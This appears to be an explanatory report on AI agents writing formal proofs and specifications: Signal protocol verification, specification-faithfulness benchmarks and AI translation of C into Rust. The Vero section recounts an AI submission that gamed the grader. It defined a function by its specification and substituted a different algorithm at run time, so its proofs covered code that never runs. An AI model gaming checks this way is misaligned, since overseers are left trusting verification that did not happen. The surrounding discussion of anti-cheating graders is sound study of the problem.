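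The specification came first. People set the security goals, an agent under their guidance turned the goals into Lean definitions and theorem statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Antipov reports that both Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 helped at this stage. The English definition of forward secrecy above would not be precise enough for Lean. A formal version has to specify which keys the thief takes and when, whether the phone has already deleted the older keys, and which messages count as earlier. A wrong choice on any of these could produce a valid theorem about a weaker kind of secrecy.

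The second component is a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors. It defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, which lets a prover connect machine code to a step of the protocol. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the design requires Bob's phone to reject any message whose 32-byte authentication tag differs from the one the phone computed. The compiled code might compare the tags eight bytes at a time, collect the differences in one register, and jump to an error routine if that register is not zero. The prover must show that the jump happens whenever any of the 256 bits differ, and that no instruction erases the recorded differences before the jump. The prover can then use the fact that the phone rejects wrong tags in the security argument, without referring to the instructions again.

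A team of agents running on Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs without human guidance. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved statement, so an agent cannot make a theorem easier by, for instance, assuming that the attacker never sends messages of its own.

Five specialists ran the project for four weeks. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and AArch64 semantics. People had to get about one line right for every 250 that the agents wrote. If the five had divided the trusted lines equally over twenty working days, each would have had 260 lines a day to review. That is feasible for experts, but it leaves little time to reconsider the definitions on which everything else depends. The agents also audited their own work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. This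 review was in addition to the kernel's check.

The summary attached to DeepMind's blog post on the project, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the length of the proofs as "over three million lines". Newzroom dot Africa, reporting on the post itself, gives over six million, which agrees with the paper. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

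The total comes to about 46 lines of proof per machine instruction, somewhat more than the 33 in OpenNET's example from the no-crash proofs. Proofs about source code can be much shorter. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which agents proved about 5,100 theorems on cryptographic algorithms written in Rust, in 125,000 lines. Only 14 proofs exceeded 500 lines, and the researchers put the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. DeepMind's proofs are longer, but they have a smaller trusted base because they do not assume the compiler is correct. DeepMind has not disclosed its project's cost.

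Signal is better evidence that people can supply specifications with AI help than the no-crash proofs are, because a property like post-compromise security takes far more work to specify. It is still a favourable case because it had two things most software lacks: a decade of academic work defining what a secure messaging protocol should do, and Signal's own published documents describing its protocol in detail.

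### Two ways to model an attacker

DeepMind's theorems fall into two groups, symbolic and computational, which differ in how they treat the cryptography.

A symbolic proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect, so an encrypted message can be read only with the right key. The attacker can intercept, delay, replay and recombine messages, but can learn new things only through a fixed list of rules, such as "from an encrypted message and its key, obtain the contents". The proof shows that no sequence of permitted moves, however long, gives the attacker the secret. It can therefore rule out errors in the logic of a protocol, such as accepting the same message twice or trusting a key that nobody has checked, but not attacks that guess a key or extract a little information from the encrypted text, because the rules don't include those moves.

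Software can also search for symbolic attacks automatically. Verifpal, a tool for analysing protocols, replaces the values in a protocol with others that the attacker knows, then checks whether any secret leaks. The number of combinations grows so fast that Verifpal could not previously finish its analysis of Signal (Symbolic Software, 2026). An improved version did finish. When the attacker could swap both people's identity keys for the attacker's own, confidentiality and authentication failed for all three messages in the model. Symbolic Software calls this the expected and correct result, since a ratchet cannot protect two people who began by trusting the wrong keys.

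In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program that runs in a feasible amount of time. Such an attacker could always succeed by guessing, so the theorem can only limit the attacker's chance of success. The proof relies on the assumption that certain basic cryptographic operations are hard to break, and shows that an attack on the protocol would break one of them.

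The security proof for the ratchet's chain of keys assumes that no feasible program can tell one output of the one-way function from random bits with an advantage of more than δ over guessing. The proof then replaces the message keys in a conversation of n messages with truly random bits, one at a time. Replacing the first key can change the attacker's chance of success by at most δ, because otherwise the attacker would be a program that violates the assumption. Each later replacement changes it by at most another δ. After n replacements, every key is random and unrelated to anything the attacker has seen, so the attacker can only guess. In the real conversation, therefore, the attacker does better than guessing by at most nδ. With about a million messages (2²⁰) and δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 2⁻⁸⁰, or roughly one in 10²⁴. A proof about the whole protocol has to add similar terms for the encryption,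 the handshake and the signatures.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover the handshake combined with the Triple Ratchet and establish confidentiality, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof establishes the handshake's secrecy against a future quantum attacker. This matters because a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until a quantum computer exists. Full post-quantum security remains unproved, because the symbolic proof covers only the handshake's secrecy and assumes that the post-quantum method itself is unbreakable.

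### Putting old bugs back

The project found no new security flaws in the code it verified. By contrast, Claude found hundreds of errors while proving that open-source libraries do not crash. Signal's code was likely to have fewer errors because it is mostly written in Rust, whose compiler prevents many memory errors, and because researchers had already verified parts of it without AI. The project did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, but these were in the written argument, not in Signal's code.

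A clean result could mean that the theorems are too weak to detect a flaw. To test this, the team took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into isolated copies of the program. One caused libsignal to save an insecure session state. The other broke the public-key check when two phones reconnected. For each copy, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program violates one of the symbolic security theorems.

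This is much more informative than a failed proof attempt. It is also evidence that the specification is not vacuous, because if an insecure program could meet it, the buggy versions might have met it too.

The test used only two bugs, though, and the researchers knew what they were when they chose them. Both violated symbolic theorems, so the test gives little information about whether the computational theorems are equally sensitive to bugs. In a harder test, outsiders would plant new bugs after the specification was final, without telling the team where they were.

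### What lies outside the proof

The theorems apply to one small program for ARM Linux, not to the apps on people's phones. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the researchers expect their results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even then, the phone apps are built separately and have their own machine code. The theorems also do not cover group chats or the use of one account on several devices. The second omission matters in practice because attackers have linked their own devices to victims' accounts and received the messages without breaking the encryption.

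DeepMind's theorems are even further removed from WhatsApp, which uses Signal's protocol but has its own software. A bug in that software would not contradict any of the theorems. Antipov cites an independent study from 2026 that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web.

The theorems also exclude key generation and assume that the phones choose their secret keys at random. If a faulty random number generator could produce only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all within seconds, even though every theorem would still hold. The identity keys must also belong to the right people, as the Verifpal result shows. Signal added an automatic key check in August 2026, but AlphaProof Code did not examine how it works in the finished app.

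The researchers also left out side channels, which are leaks through physical effects such as running time or power use. For example, if the code that compares authentication tags stops at the first byte that differs, it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right, and an attacker with a precise clock could discover the correct tag one byte at a time. The model of AArch64 describes only what instructions compute, so it doesn't distinguish between programs that give the same results at different speeds. Proofs can cover some of these leaks if the model includes them. Verified Garbage included constant running time among its requirements, and Nasrabadi's thesis deals with side channels that arise inside the processor.

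### An assumption that AI may have weakened

The computational theorems also depend on the underlying mathematical problems being hard to solve. Nobody has proved that recovering the secret numbers in a Diffie–Hellman exchange is hard. Cryptographers believe it because decades of attempts have failed, and until recently only people had made those attempts.

Twenty-five days after DeepMind published the Signal proofs, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have existed as long as the methods have. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute.

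Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which on December 2 called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, starting with critical systems. They are also speeding up safeguards to stop people from using their models to attack cryptography. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) reports that these safeguards cover both internal and commercial models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping the methods and dates of discovery secret for now, according to 吕's *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (2026).

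The statement does not specify which methods are affected. The most likely candidates are the older public-key methods, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which replace them and rest on different mathematics. Signal's elliptic-curve exchange is one of these older methods. Few people know whether Signal's curve is affected, so its users cannot yet judge how much assurance the computational theorems still provide.

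Lean's kernel would still accept the proofs after the discovery of a weakness of this kind, because each theorem has the form "if these operations are hard to break, then the protocol is secure". But the guarantee would be weaker. In the ratchet example, a discovery that raised δ from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ would raise the limit on the attacker's advantage from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 1, which places no restriction on the attacker. Checking the code could not reveal the problem, because the code would still do what the specification requires.

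If a new algorithm broke elliptic-curve cryptography, Signal's design would limit the damage. The handshake mixes elliptic-curve and post-quantum secrets, so an attacker who has recorded a conversation must break both to read it. The symbolic theorem about future quantum attackers is also relevant, because it concerns an attacker who can break elliptic-curve cryptography, and whether they use a quantum computer or a new algorithm makes little difference to the handshake's secrecy. Authentication is more vulnerable, because the handshake still identifies people by elliptic-curve keys alone. Someone who could compute Alice's secret identity key from her public one could start new conversations in her name.

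The post-quantum methods also rest on unproved assumptions. Signal's methods use ML-KEM, a NIST standard, or its close predecessor Kyber. The security of both depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has recently published papers on lattice cryptography, but the joint statement describes the newly found weaknesses as unrelated to those papers.

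## Whether AI-written specifications say what was meant

Human experts reviewed every theorem statement in the Signal project, a job that no proof checker can do. AI agents now write formal models and specifications as well as proofs, so people need to know how often a formal model behaves differently from the running code, or a specification requires something other than what they wanted, and how to catch such mismatches.

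### Code and proofs for 43 projects

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests whether agents can write whole verified projects instead of single functions. It restates in Lean the data types, function signatures and intended behaviour of 43 existing software projects, 30 in Python and 13 in languages built for verification. The restated projects include 2,705 specifications. In a simple banking example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. An agent has 90 minutes to write the functions and prove every specification about them. A project counts as solved only if no proof is missing, since a missing proof may hide a bug.

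OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, solved 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at its default setting solved 2 each. Ten projects remained unsolved by any agent, even in a second round in which the agents received working code and only had to write the proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so today's scores would probably be higher.

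The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, and most of the rest were hard because they cover every state a program can reach. In one unsolved project, a piggy bank that runs on a blockchain, all the agents proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 each concern a single transaction, for example that nobody can insert a negative amount. The other six must hold after any sequence of transactions, for example that the balance in the piggy bank's own records always matches the balance on the blockchain.

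There are infinitely many such sequences, so a prover needs an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every transaction preserves. The property people care about is often not preserved by itself, so the prover has to find a stronger one that is. In a project that GPT-5.5 did solve, it had to show that making a batch of deposits at once has the same effect as making them one by one. The proof worked only after the agent combined five facts about the intermediate state into one claim.

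Agents also tended to treat their own code as fixed. On a polynomial library, Claude Opus 4.8 left 76 scratch files, 16 of which contained attempts to prove the same lemma, that a function it had written agreed with the benchmark's version. The agent could have made the lemma trivial by rewriting its function to match that version exactly.

### A proof about code that never runs

Ye and colleagues took precautions against cheating. Their grader copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh copy of the project, so an agent gains nothing by weakening a specification. It rejects proofs that use any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The researchers then use automatic rules and an AI judge to look for definitions that make proofs trivial, such as a definition of "less than or equal to" that holds for any two numbers.

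The cleverest trick appeared during the benchmark's development, in a project about finding the shortest route through a network. One submission defined its function as "the length of the shortest route", with no method for finding it. Lean allows this, and the function meets its specification almost by definition. The submission then used a Lean feature that substitutes a different function when the program runs, here an ordinary route-finding algorithm. Every proof was valid, but the proofs covered only the original definition, not the algorithm that would run.

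The substitute gave the same answers as the benchmark's own code on 20,440 test networks, so testing would not have revealed the trick either. The grader now rejects any solution that uses this feature.

Agents can also meet a specification honestly with an impractical program. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to reason about, and no agent proved more than 12 of the 19 specifications for it. When they could write their own code, three of the four agents wrote a program that tries every possible assignment and picks the lowest-cost one, and they proved all 19. The specifications required the lowest-cost assignment but set no limit on running time. For 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take the program about 77 years to check at a billion a second.

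### Mistakes that a proof attempt exposes

Ye and colleagues had reviewed every specification by hand, but agents still found 38 wrong ones during development. An agent that could not prove a specification was allowed to submit a proof that no program could meet it, that it contradicted another specification, or that the reference code violated it.

Two specifications for Base64, a way of writing data as text, were impossible to satisfy together. The first required a function to return a special value for the character "=". The second required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order, including "=". Most of the other errors were mistranslated definitions or missing conditions.

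This kind of audit works when a specification requires too much, because a proof attempt then gets stuck and the agent can look for the reason. A specification that requires too little doesn't block the proof, since the correct program still meets it, but many incorrect programs meet it too.

Evidence for this difference comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written Lean specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents based on three different models work through all 161 problems. They concluded that 80 of the specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

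In 15 problems, the mistake was to write "and" where the meaning required "if … then". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. The specification "If the list is not empty, then the result is its largest number" requires nothing when the list is empty. If it is mistakenly written as "The list is not empty, and the result is its largest number", no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

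Claude proved code correct against 34 of the 81 faulty specifications. It succeeded in 13 of the 17 cases where the mistake weakened the specification, and in 21 of the other 64. Attempts to prove code correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Sosso and colleagues found most of the others by having an agent write its own specification from the English description and then try to prove that the two specifications were equivalent.

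### Specifications that require too little

The share of programs that a verifier accepts can be almost meaningless. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs for Dafny's automatic verifier, using Claude Opus 4.7 with ten attempts at each of 164 short exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the results were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate definition of a correct result.

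These figures reflect the metric more than the model. The example program in the prompt had no postcondition, and Claude may have copied its form. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. Vempaty and colleagues therefore also report results from their own system, which requires such a reference for every component. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, though some of the failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves.

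A larger study compared several kinds of evidence on the same specifications. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, collected 13,716 files in which AI models had written specifications and proofs for Rust programs. They put the ones that the Verus verifier accepted through three checks:

- whether the specification is vacuous, because no input meets its precondition or because every output meets its postcondition;
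- whether it accepts known right answers and rejects known wrong ones;
- whether Verus can prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

Only 42.3% passed all three. In one case, a function had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the specification.

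The true share of good specifications is probably higher than 42.3%, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ, and because the references were unreliable too. Wang and colleagues found likely defects in 36 of the 61 references they had picked out as suspicious. After they repaired one of the 36, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

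### How a false claim becomes provable

Specifications usually start as ordinary language, so autoformalization, which translates them into formal statements, can also change their meaning. Outside software, people can use it to check an AI model's mathematical reasoning by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it, but this works only if the translation of a false step is also false.

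Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested this on 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as correct. They had a language model alter each step to make it wrong, then gave both versions to eight translation systems. If a prover could prove the translation of a wrong step, the system had almost certainly changed its meaning. One of their examples works like this:

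1. The correct step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 3ˣ × 3², or 5 × 9.
2. The altered step has 51 instead of 45. This is false, because x ≈ 1.465 satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and gives 45.
3. Kimina, a model trained specially for autoformalization, translated the altered step with x as a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3ˣ is never 5.
4. An "if … then" statement is false only if there is a case where the first part holds and the second does not. Here the first part never holds, so the statement is true and Lean accepts a proof of it. The same proof would work with 1,000 in place of 51.

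Kimina had translated the correct step properly, with x as a real number. All four specialised systems often turned false steps into provable statements in this way, and those best at translating correct steps did it most. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training on correct Lean proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less often.

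A precondition that no input can meet has the same effect on software. Every program satisfies the specification, including one that does nothing.

### What newer models get right

Lean can confirm that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured this gap in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), using 227 statements from university mathematics. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and a search tool, produced well-formed translations of 87.2% of them. Two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked all the rejected translations and confirmed that most were real errors.

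The feedback the agent received is part of the explanation. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 percentage points on average, but statements that the judges rejected made up nearly half of that gain. An agent can fix the errors Lean reports by changing what the statement means.

Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better. Each had one attempt per statement and no tools, and the judge accepted its translations of 83.3% of the statements. Two AI models then reviewed the 54 well-formed translations that the judge had rejected. They attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by the judge. These results call for caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and nobody reviewed the translations that the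 judge had accepted. Even so, the improvement is too large for these problems to explain entirely.

The CLEVER audit supports the same conclusion. Claude's specifications were arguably valid for up to 98.8% of the problems, though this figure rests mostly on the agents' judgment. About half of the specifications written by people were arguably wrong. Training on proofs gives a model no direct practice at writing specifications, but models have become much better at it.

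Textbook statements and short exercises are relatively easy cases, however, because somebody has already written down in a few sentences what they mean. Even these descriptions can be ambiguous. For 13 of CLEVER's problems, the description allowed two defensible readings, and the agents' specifications never matched the one the benchmark had chosen. A model has to ask which reading was meant, because it cannot resolve that kind of ambiguity by being more careful.

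### Models that differ from the real system

People often verify a simplified formal model of a large system because the full code is too complicated. In SysMoBench, a benchmark in which AI writes formal models of real concurrent and distributed systems, the models had nearly perfect syntax but scored only about 46% on conformance to the real code. If a model leaves out a step in which two machines can interfere with each other, a proof that they never interfere in the model does not show that they never interfere in the real system.

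Partial verification creates a related problem. SP1 is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the certificate without rerunning the program. Gaps in SP1 came to light after an announcement that parts of it were formally verified. Users need to know that nobody can produce a certificate for a false result, and a single flaw in an unverified part, or in how the parts fit together, can make that possible.

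### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to keep a formal model of a program faithful is to have a tool derive it from the code. The Aeneas project does this for Rust, and DeepMind's Signal proofs start from the machine code. Then no person or AI has to describe the program by hand and risk leaving out a step. But the tool must be trusted, because an error in it affects every proof that uses it. Deriving the model from the code also doesn't help ensure that the specification matches what was intended.

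Where no such tool exists, engineers can run the formal model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, as Anthropic did with its Python interpreter. This method misses behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. It also cannot establish that a proof is about the code that runs, so the route-finding trick would have passed any such comparison.

A specification needs a different test, because it has to reject wrong behaviour as well as accept right behaviour. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, built such a test from 581 problems on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. They converted AI-written specifications into code that can run on specific inputs and outputs. They illustrate the method with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number is absent:

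| Kind of test | Example | Correct verdict | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept | The specification forbids repeated numbers |
| Invalid input | 3, 2, 3 | Reject | It does not require a sorted list |
| Right output | −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | Accept | It does not allow for absent numbers |
| Wrong output | 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | Reject | It allows any position of 20, though the first is 1 |

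Some of the tests were inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs, and these revealed errors that the site's official tests had missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for between 51.1% and 57.8%. An AI judge that only read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

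The measured success rate fell as Agarwal and colleagues added more tests, so some of the specifications that passed are probably wrong too. DeepMind applied the same idea to a whole program by putting old bugs back into Signal. Both methods depend on someone knowing what counts as wrong behaviour, which is straightforward for a sorted list but much harder for a specification of harm in the physical world.

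Every project falls back on human review, which is slow. In *KaPilot* (2026), two verification experts spent over 30 hours judging AI-written specifications for Rust code. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four graduate-level experts needed about eight person-months to mark where formal statements departed from their originals. Review is also less reliable than the time it takes would suggest. Manual review missed the 38 errors in Vero, and people wrote the faulty specifications in CLEVER.

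Experts also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed only about 70% to 75% of the time on 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected. One disputed statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looked like a word-for-word translation. But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library gives those an "inverse" of zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. To see the error, a reviewer had to know this convention, which the statement does not mention. Three reviewers gave the translation scores of 10, 5 and 2.

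Reviewers can save time by starting with disagreements between specifications, as the CLEVER audit did. If two specifications written independently from the same description are not equivalent, a reviewer can look at an input on which they differ and decide which is right. This is far easier than searching a long specification for omissions. The method misses mistakes that both specifications share. On one CLEVER problem, GPT-5.4 reproduced the error in the reference specification and then proved the two equivalent.

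Reviewers could also use an AI judge to choose which specifications to read, but its warnings become less useful as the specifications improve. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong specifications and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 specifications are wrong, it flags 270 of them and 70 right ones, so about four in five warnings are real. If only 10 are wrong, it misses one and flags the other 9 along with 99 right ones, so reviewers have to go through 108 warnings to find 9 errors.

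## Translating old C and C++ into safer languages

Memory safety is a useful specification that applies to every program. It requires that the program never read or write memory that it should not. The compilers of some languages check most of this property each time they build a program, so once an old C program is translated into such a language, every later version is checked too.

Translating old C and C++ code into a safer language by hand costs too much for most projects. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. AI models can now produce a translation for less than a dollar a line, but people still need evidence that the new program does what the old one did.

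### Why C allows memory errors

A C program can hold the address of a piece of memory, known as a pointer, and read or write there. The pointer does not record how much memory belongs to it or whether the program may still use that memory. In Wallach's example, a program copies the user's password attempt into a buffer with eight slots and keeps a flag, initially 0, that records whether the password was right. If the attempt is too long, the program keeps copying past the end of the buffer and can overwrite the flag, which lets the user in without the password.

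Another common error is use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory and later uses a pointer to it, when the memory may already hold something else. C++ offers safer tools than C but still permits both errors.

Rust prevents out-of-bounds access and use-after-free in different ways. A Rust array carries its length, and an attempt to access memory outside the array causes a panic, which stops the program. To prevent use-after-free, the compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects the program if a reference could outlast what it refers to. The compiler also prevents one part of a program from changing data while another part holds an ordinary reference to it. A panic is still a crash, and Wallach attributes a November 2025 Cloudflare outage to one, but it does not give an attacker control of the program's memory.

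Some jobs, such as calling a C library or controlling hardware, need raw pointers like those in C. Rust permits them in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to ensure what the compiler cannot check. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) points out that most of Rust's other checks still apply there. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code relies on. A June 2026 talk on Lean attributes about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust's ecosystem to unsafe code.

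According to Wallach, roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome involve memory errors. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) reports that Android's share fell from 76% to 24% in six years, and Vander Stoep reports that it dropped below 20% in 2025. Google estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 in its Rust code.

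The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, a buffer overflow in unsafe code that Google fixed before release. People have also had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. Neither point comes close to explaining a 5,000-fold difference. But Google concentrates on new code, so Android is good evidence for writing new code in Rust and weaker evidence for translating old programs into it.

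### One function in four steps

This C function returns the largest of n bytes, starting at address p:

```c
uint8_t largest(const uint8_t *p, size_t n) {
    uint8_t m = p[0];
    for (size_t i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (p[i] > m) m = p[i];
    return m;
}
```

Nothing guarantees that n matches the number of bytes at p. If a caller has an eight-byte buffer but passes n = 10, the function reads two bytes past the end of the buffer. If n is 0, it still reads p[0].

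A literal translation keeps the pointer and the separate length:

```rust
unsafe fn largest(p: *const u8, n: usize) -> u8 {
    let mut m = *p;
    let mut i = 1;
    while i < n {
        if *p.add(i) > m { m = *p.add(i); }
        i += 1;
    }
    m
}
```

An older tool, C2Rust, produces code of this kind automatically. According to kirancodes.me, it uses raw pointers because C does not record how long a pointer stays valid or whether two pointers overlap. The result has the same memory errors as the original and is often much harder to read. In Wallach's keynote, a three-line greeting program grows to more than 30 lines. But developers can then improve the program piece by piece in Rust.

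A Rust programmer would write the function differently:

```rust
fn largest(bytes: &[u8]) -> Option<u8> {
    bytes.iter().copied().max()
}
```

The input is now a slice, which keeps the address and the length together, so a caller in safe Rust cannot pass a wrong length. The function returns None for an empty slice, and the compiler makes the caller handle that case. But existing C programs cannot call this version directly. They need a wrapper that uses unsafe code to build a slice from p and n, and that wrapper relies on the caller to pass the correct n. The full gain comes only when the callers are also in Rust.

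The compiler does not check that the new function returns the right byte. If the translator had treated the bytes as signed numbers, 200 would count as −56, and the function would return 100 when given 100 and 200. Running both versions on the same inputs would reveal this error, but only if some input contained a byte above 127. The C function has no defined result for an empty input, so testing cannot determine what the new function should do there. Returning None is a new decision that somebody has to approve.

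A specification could require the function to return None for an empty slice, and otherwise a byte m that occurs in the slice and is at least as large as every other byte in it. To prove this, note that m is the largest byte so far after the function reads the first one. The function then replaces m whenever it reads a larger byte, so m is the largest in the slice when it finishes. This proof covers slices of every length, and it would fail for the version with signed numbers.

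### Proofs about Rust code at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, published in July 2026, describes such proofs for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use. The work has four parts:

1. Engineers write an algorithm in ordinary safe Rust, with whatever optimizations it needs.
2. The Aeneas tool translates the compiler's internal version of that code into functions in Lean.
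3. AI agents help translate the public standard for the algorithm into Lean. People review the result line by line against the standard, and run it on the official test values.
4. Agents prove that the code and the standard give the same result for every valid input, and Lean checks the proof.

Aeneas depends on Rust's rules about references. In C, two pointers can point to the same array, so anyone proving something about a function that changes one array has to consider what else might change. Rust guarantees that no other code can use an array while a function has permission to modify it. Aeneas can therefore turn a function that modifies an array into a Lean function that takes one array and returns another, which is far easier to reason about.

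Microsoft illustrates this with a step of ML-KEM, a post-quantum cryptography standard. The step uses three nested loops to transform an array of 256 numbers. The Rust function overwrites its array, while the Lean function returns either a new array or a value indicating that the program panicked. The theorem states that, for every array that represents a valid polynomial, the function returns the result defined by the standard, which also rules out a panic on those inputs.

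Microsoft has completed the proofs for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and preview versions of Windows already run the code. The company is extending the verification work to AES-GCM, ML-DSA and other algorithms. Son Ho, who works on the project, said in the Lean talk that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it."

Unlike the Signal proofs, Microsoft's assume that the Rust compiler, Aeneas, and small, hand-reviewed models of special processor instructions are correct. In exchange, engineers keep ordinary source code and can see on a dashboard which theorem covers each function, along with its preconditions and remaining assumptions. When someone changes the code, the tools rebuild the Lean version and rerun the proofs.

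The method also works outside Microsoft. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using Aeneas and similar tools on production cryptographic code. The SymCrypt engineers, however, are writing new implementations that follow detailed standards. Their project gives strong evidence that proofs about Rust are practical, but little evidence about whether AI can safely translate an old C program that has no written specification.

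### What TRACTOR's translators can do

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding work on that harder problem. Its TRACTOR programme, which Wallach manages, began in June 2025 with six teams. The goal, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, is to produce code that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work. A group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results.

The latest published results come from Intel. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that translates C into Rust one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that others depend on. The tool forbids unsafe code in the main translation and has the model retry until the code compiles. It then adds a C-compatible wrapper, puts the new piece into the old program, and runs the tests on the mixed C and Rust code.

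Intel's team tried the tool on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, which the evaluators had chosen for their difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 translations passed all their tests when the tool got no test feedback during translation, and 75 did when it got feedback. With GPT-5.4, feedback raised the number from 63 to 70. In *CRUST-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, the best model had solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% when it could respond to error messages. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but translators have clearly improved. Some of the 80 projects have only one test, though, so passing every test can be weak evidence that a translation is correct.

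A larger experiment shows how much the tests matter. Arvinte and Cornelius used a model to translate a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for managing versions of files, without using the program's tests. The model turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of safe Rust, all of which compiled. The basic help command worked, but other commands crashed immediately. The model had left several file functions as empty stubs. Elsewhere, its code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, which is memory-safe but gave the wrong answer every time.

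An AI agent and a developer repaired the program in eight hours, with model costs of about $6.50. The official benchmark script then ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right results on a large repository. The repair was cheap, but these checks didn't cover most of the program's behaviour.

AI can write tests where they are missing. Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 C libraries at an average cost of $13 per library. The tests covered 88% of branches on average and were as useful for guiding translation as the experts' tests. Tests derived from the old program can show only that the new one behaves the same way, even where the old behaviour was a mistake.

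Wallach says that translation is hard and that "evidence of code equivalence is harder still". Another TRACTOR team is therefore building a separate tool for correctness alongside its translator, as Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes.

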